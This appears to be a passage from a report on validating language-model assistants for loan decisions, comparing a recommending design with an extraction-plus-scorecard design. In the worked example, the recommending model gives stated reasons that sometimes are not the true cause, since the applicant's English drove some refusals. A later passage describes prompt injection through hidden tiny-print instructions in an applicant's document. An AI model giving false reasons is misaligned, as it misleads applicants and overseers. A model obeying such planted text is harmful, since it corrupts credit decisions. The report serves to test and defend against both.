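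Khatchadourian and Franco's results fit this pattern. They ran each task 16 times per condition on five models. At temperature zero, GPT-OSS-120B gave identical output in only 12.5% of runs (interval 3.5–36.0%), while two models with 7 and 8 billion weights did so every time. Database queries stayed identical even at a temperature of 0.2, but answers based on retrieved documents often varied. Khatchadourian and Franco's conclusion that only the small models suit every regulated task is too strong, because 16 identical answers out of 16 are compatible with a true rate of about 81%, and the five models differ in more than size. Their measure also counts one changed character as a failure, but a supervisor will care more about whether the decision changed.

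Suppliers could offer repeatable answers, but this would slow their servers. In an example from *LLM-42* (2026), a server handling 11 ordinary requests produced 931 tokens per second. When one of the 11 had to be repeatable, the speed for all of them fell to about 415. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes software with an average slowdown of about 34%, compared with the 61.5% that Thinking Machines Lab had reported. A bank that runs an open-weight model on its own computers could accept such a slowdown for credit decisions, but a bank that rents its model usually can't make that choice.

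The bank should therefore treat the stored output as the record of what the assistant recommended, and use reruns to test how stable that recommendation was. If 20 reruns of a stored prompt all recommend refusal, the original recommendation was probably stable. If only 12 do, the recommendation depended partly on chance, and an officer should decide the case without it.

### When the supplier withholds evidence

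A bank that rents its model can store everything it sends and receives, but evidence about the model's internal process has to come from the supplier. The file should identify that evidence as the supplier's, because the bank cannot check it.

Some suppliers also hide the reasoning text or return only a summary of it. If the summary doesn't mention an applicant's English, the bank can't tell whether the reasoning didn't mention it or the summary left it out. The bank also can't cut or corrupt the original text to see whether the recommendation depends on it. It could instruct the assistant to write an assessment in its visible answer before giving a recommendation, and test that text instead. But the hidden reasoning comes first and may already have determined the recommendation.

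The supplier may also update the model without changing its name, or change the software that runs it. According to Khatchadourian and Franco, Anthropic reported in September 2025 that its Claude models had produced random anomalies because a sampling program malfunctioned at certain batch sizes only. A bank that had insisted on a fixed model version would still have been exposed to that fault.

A contract can partly compensate. The bank should ask for notice of changes, a dated version that stays available for a fixed period, and enough time to run the old and new versions side by side. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) also recommends reviewing incident reporting, responsibility for errors, and the options for leaving the supplier.

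The bank can look for unannounced changes by submitting the same 300 applications every week and comparing the recommendations with stored ones. Suppose that six recommendations (2%) differ on average when the assistant hasn't changed. If the bank investigates whenever 13 or more differ, it will have a false alarm about once every two and a half years. An update that raised the rate to 6% would trigger an investigation in the first week about nine times out of ten. The check would miss a change that affects only the assistant's stated reasons, or only types of application that aren't among the 300.

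### One lender, two designs

The numbers in this example are invented. A lender receives an application form, bank statements and a covering letter from each applicant, and considers two ways of using a language model.

In design A, the model reads everything, recommends approval or refusal, and gives a main reason and a second reason. A loan officer then decides. In design B, the model reads only the form and the statements, and extracts the applicant's credit utilisation, missed payments and years at her address. The scorecard from the start of this report calculates a score from these three fields, and the lender declines anyone who scores above zero.

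#### Testing the reasons in design A

The lender's validators draw a random sample of 120 refusals. In each application, they change the factor given as the main reason to a favourable value everywhere it appears, run the new version five times and take the majority answer. The recommendation changes to approval in 78 cases, or 65%, with a 95% interval from about 56% to 73%. When they resubmit the 120 applications unaltered, only two recommendations change, so random variation between runs explains few of the 78 changes.

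The favourable value has to be an ordinary one, such as the five years that a typical accepted applicant has lived at their address. If the validators used 30 years, the assistant might approve the applicant because it gives extra credit for such a long residence. The test would then wrongly confirm short residence as a reason for the refusal, even if her one year had never counted against her.

The other 42 cases don't show that the assistant gave false reasons, because a second reason may also have been enough for a refusal. This can happen with the scorecard too. An applicant with 90% utilisation, three missed payments and one year at her address scores 2.1. Reducing her utilisation to 30% lowers the score to 0.3, and removing the missed payments instead lowers it to 0.6, so neither change alone gets her approved. Making both changes lowers it to −1.2.

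The validators therefore test two more versions of the 42 applications, one with only the second reason changed and one with both changed.

| Main reason changed | Second reason changed | Both changed | Refusals | What the pattern shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | Not tested | Not tested | 78 | The refusal depended on the main reason |
| Decline | Decline | Approve | 24 | Either reason was enough |
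| Decline | Approve | Approve | 7 | Only the second reason made a difference |
| Decline | Decline | Decline | 11 | Something else was enough |

The stated main reason therefore mattered in 102 of the 120 refusals, or 85%, with an interval from about 78% to 90%. For the 11 refusals in the last row, the validators restore the original facts and correct only the English in the covering letter. Seven become approvals, so the English in the letter had caused those refusals and the stated reasons were false. Nothing the validators try changes the other four. Even if the main reason mattered in all four, the figure would be 106 of 120, with an interval from about 81% to 93%. The claim fails because the lender had set a minimum of 95%.

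#### Testing the fields in design B

For design B, two people read the documents for 400 random applications and agree on the correct value of each of the 1,200 fields. The model got 18 fields wrong, each in a different application, for an error rate of 1.5%, with an interval from about 1.0% to 2.4%.

The effect of an error depends on the field's coefficient in the scorecard and on how close the applicant is to the cut-off. An applicant with 55% utilisation, one missed payment and three years at her address scores −0.15, and the lender should approve her. If the model reads 58% instead of 55%, her score rises to −0.06 and the lender still approves her. If it counts two missed payments instead of one, her score rises to 0.35 and the lender wrongly declines her.

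An error can also distort the reasons without changing the decision. Suppose an applicant who scores 1.3 has lived at her address for one year, but the model reads seven. Her score falls to 0.7, and the lender still declines her, but its letter won't mention her short time at the address because seven years is longer than the reference applicant's five.

The validators recalculate all 18 scores with the correct values. Three declined applicants should have been approved, and two approved applicants should have been declined. Four others were rightly declined but received the wrong leading reason, and the remaining nine errors had no effect on the decision or the leading reason. The sample contained 140 refusals, so seven of them, or 5%, were wrong or gave the wrong leading reason.

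So design B can also produce false explanations, but a clerk can find these errors by comparing three numbers with the documents. In design A, an officer could read the whole application and still not see that the letter had determined the outcome.

The errors are also concentrated among the 60 applicants who sent photographs of their statements instead of the original files. The model got 11 of their 180 fields wrong, or 6.1%, compared with 7 of 1,020, or 0.7%, for everyone else. This difference would not be visible in a file that reported only the average.

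### The evidence side by side

The lender set all the limits before the tests. The second row uses its March test of covering letters.

| Design | Claim | Evidence | Result | Gap | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The stated main reason matters in at least 95% of refusals | 120 refusals, with reasons changed separately and together | 102 of 120 (85%, interval 78–90%) | Four refusals remain unexplained | Rejected |
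| A | Correcting the letter changes at most 1% of recommendations | 1,000 matched pairs | 40 changed, against 5 in unaltered reruns | Nobody knows why the English matters | Rejected |
| A | At most 4% of recommended loans default within a year | None yet | None yet | The evidence takes a year and excludes refused applicants | Open |
| B | At most 2.5% of extracted fields are wrong | 1,200 fields that two people also read | 18 wrong (1.5%, interval 1.0–2.4%) | Much higher error rate for photographed statements | Accepted, except for photographs |
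| B | Extraction errors change at most 3% of decisions | Scores recalculated with the correct values | 5 of 400 (1.3%, interval 0.5–2.9%) | Doesn't count distorted reasons | Accepted, if staff check refusals |
| B | The covering letter has no effect | Program code and 50 stored prompts | The program never sends the letter | Names on statements might affect the model's accuracy | Accepted for the letter only |

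The scorecard needs its own validation. In the United States, the April 2026 guidance covers the scorecard, because the exclusion of generative AI applies only to the extraction step. The Federal Reserve and OCC name the quality of a model's inputs as one source of its risk, so the extraction results belong in the scorecard's file too.

### Reviewing the file

A reviewer who wasn't involved in the tests now has to decide what the lender may do with each design. She should ask the following questions before reading the conclusions.

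| Question | Grounds for rejecting the file |
|---|---|
| What may the system do, and when must it pass a case to a person? | The limits are too vague to test |
| Can staff produce the full records of ten decisions that the reviewer picks? | A record lacks the prompt, the model version or the officer's action |
| Which test run produced each figure? | A figure has no date, version or run number |
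| When did the lender set its limits? | After it had seen the results |
| How often does the answer change when the input doesn't? | Nobody measured it |
| Which tests failed, and which did the lender abandon? | The file contains only successes |
| What did the supplier withhold? | The file treats missing evidence as a good result |
| What happens if an applicant's document contains instructions to the model? | Nobody tried it |
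| Can officers disagree with the system in practice? | They have no time or authority to do so, or nobody has checked |

The question about instructions concerns prompt injection, in which someone hides text in a document to manipulate the model. An applicant could add a line in tiny print telling the model to report no missed payments. In design B, the lender could catch the false value by comparing the extracted field with the credit bureau's record. In design A, the hidden text could influence the whole recommendation.

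For the last question, Greenberg Traurig reports that under the OCC's framework, a reviewer should have the expertise, information, capacity and authority to reject or halt an action. To check this, the person examining the file can ask the lender to plant 30 wrong recommendations among test applications. If the loan officers correct only nine, their review is a weak safeguard, even if they sign every form.

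In this case, the reviewer should reject design A for credit decisions. A tighter instruction or a better model might reduce the letter's influence, but the lender would have to test the new version before using it. In the meantime, the lender could run design A without showing anyone its recommendations, and check after a year how the loans design A would have refused turned out.

She can approve design B with three limits on its use:

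- Staff compare all three fields with the documents before the lender sends any refusal.
- They also check approvals with scores between −0.5 and 0, because one overlooked missed payment lowers a score by 0.5.
- Staff enter the data by hand when an applicant sends photographs.

The approval should also state which changes require new tests. If the model version, the extraction instructions or the types of bank statement change, the fields must be tested again. If the cut-off or coefficients change, the lender must recalculate how extraction errors affect decisions. If the weekly check raises an alarm, or several applicants complain about the same error, staff should enter all the fields by hand until someone has found the cause. In the EU, Article 26 requires a lender that has reason to think a high-risk system presents a serious risk to suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities.

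Finally, the reviewer should ask the validators to run a test that's missing from the file, in which they change only the names on a set of statements and compare the extracted fields. If the model misreads statements more often when they have foreign names, the lender could disadvantage applicants with those names even though the scorecard never uses the name.

### What each design can tell a refused applicant

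In design A, the lender can't write an honest refusal letter until it has rerun that applicant's own file. If changing the main reason in the rerun reverses the recommendation, the letter can give that reason. If either of two reasons was enough for a refusal, the letter has to give both, because an applicant who corrects only one will be refused again. If only the second reason made a difference, the letter should give that one first.

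If the covering letter decided the case, the lender could truthfully say so, but it should instead reconsider the application without the letter. If no change reverses the recommendation, the lender doesn't know the reason for it and shouldn't rely on it to refuse the applicant. An officer has to decide the case from the documents and give her own reasons.

In design B, the lender can tell every refused applicant which values it used, where it found them and how much each added to her score. For the applicant with 80% utilisation and two missed payments, the letter could add that she would have been approved at 30% utilisation, which would lower her score from 1.3 to −0.2. If the lender misread her statement, she can see the wrong number and correct it. Applicants in the EU are also entitled to know that a language model read their documents.

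The drawback of design B is that it ignores everything outside the three fields. Suppose an applicant missed two payments while she was in hospital, has paid on time ever since, and explains this in her letter. A good loan officer would take the explanation into account, and the model in design A might too. The scorecard treats her like anyone else with two missed payments. The lender may lose good customers this way without finding out.

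The lender can recover some of them by letting refused applicants ask an officer to read their letters. The officer would then decide those cases and give her own reasons. The lender should still compare her decisions on well-written and clumsy letters, because officers can mark people down for their English too.
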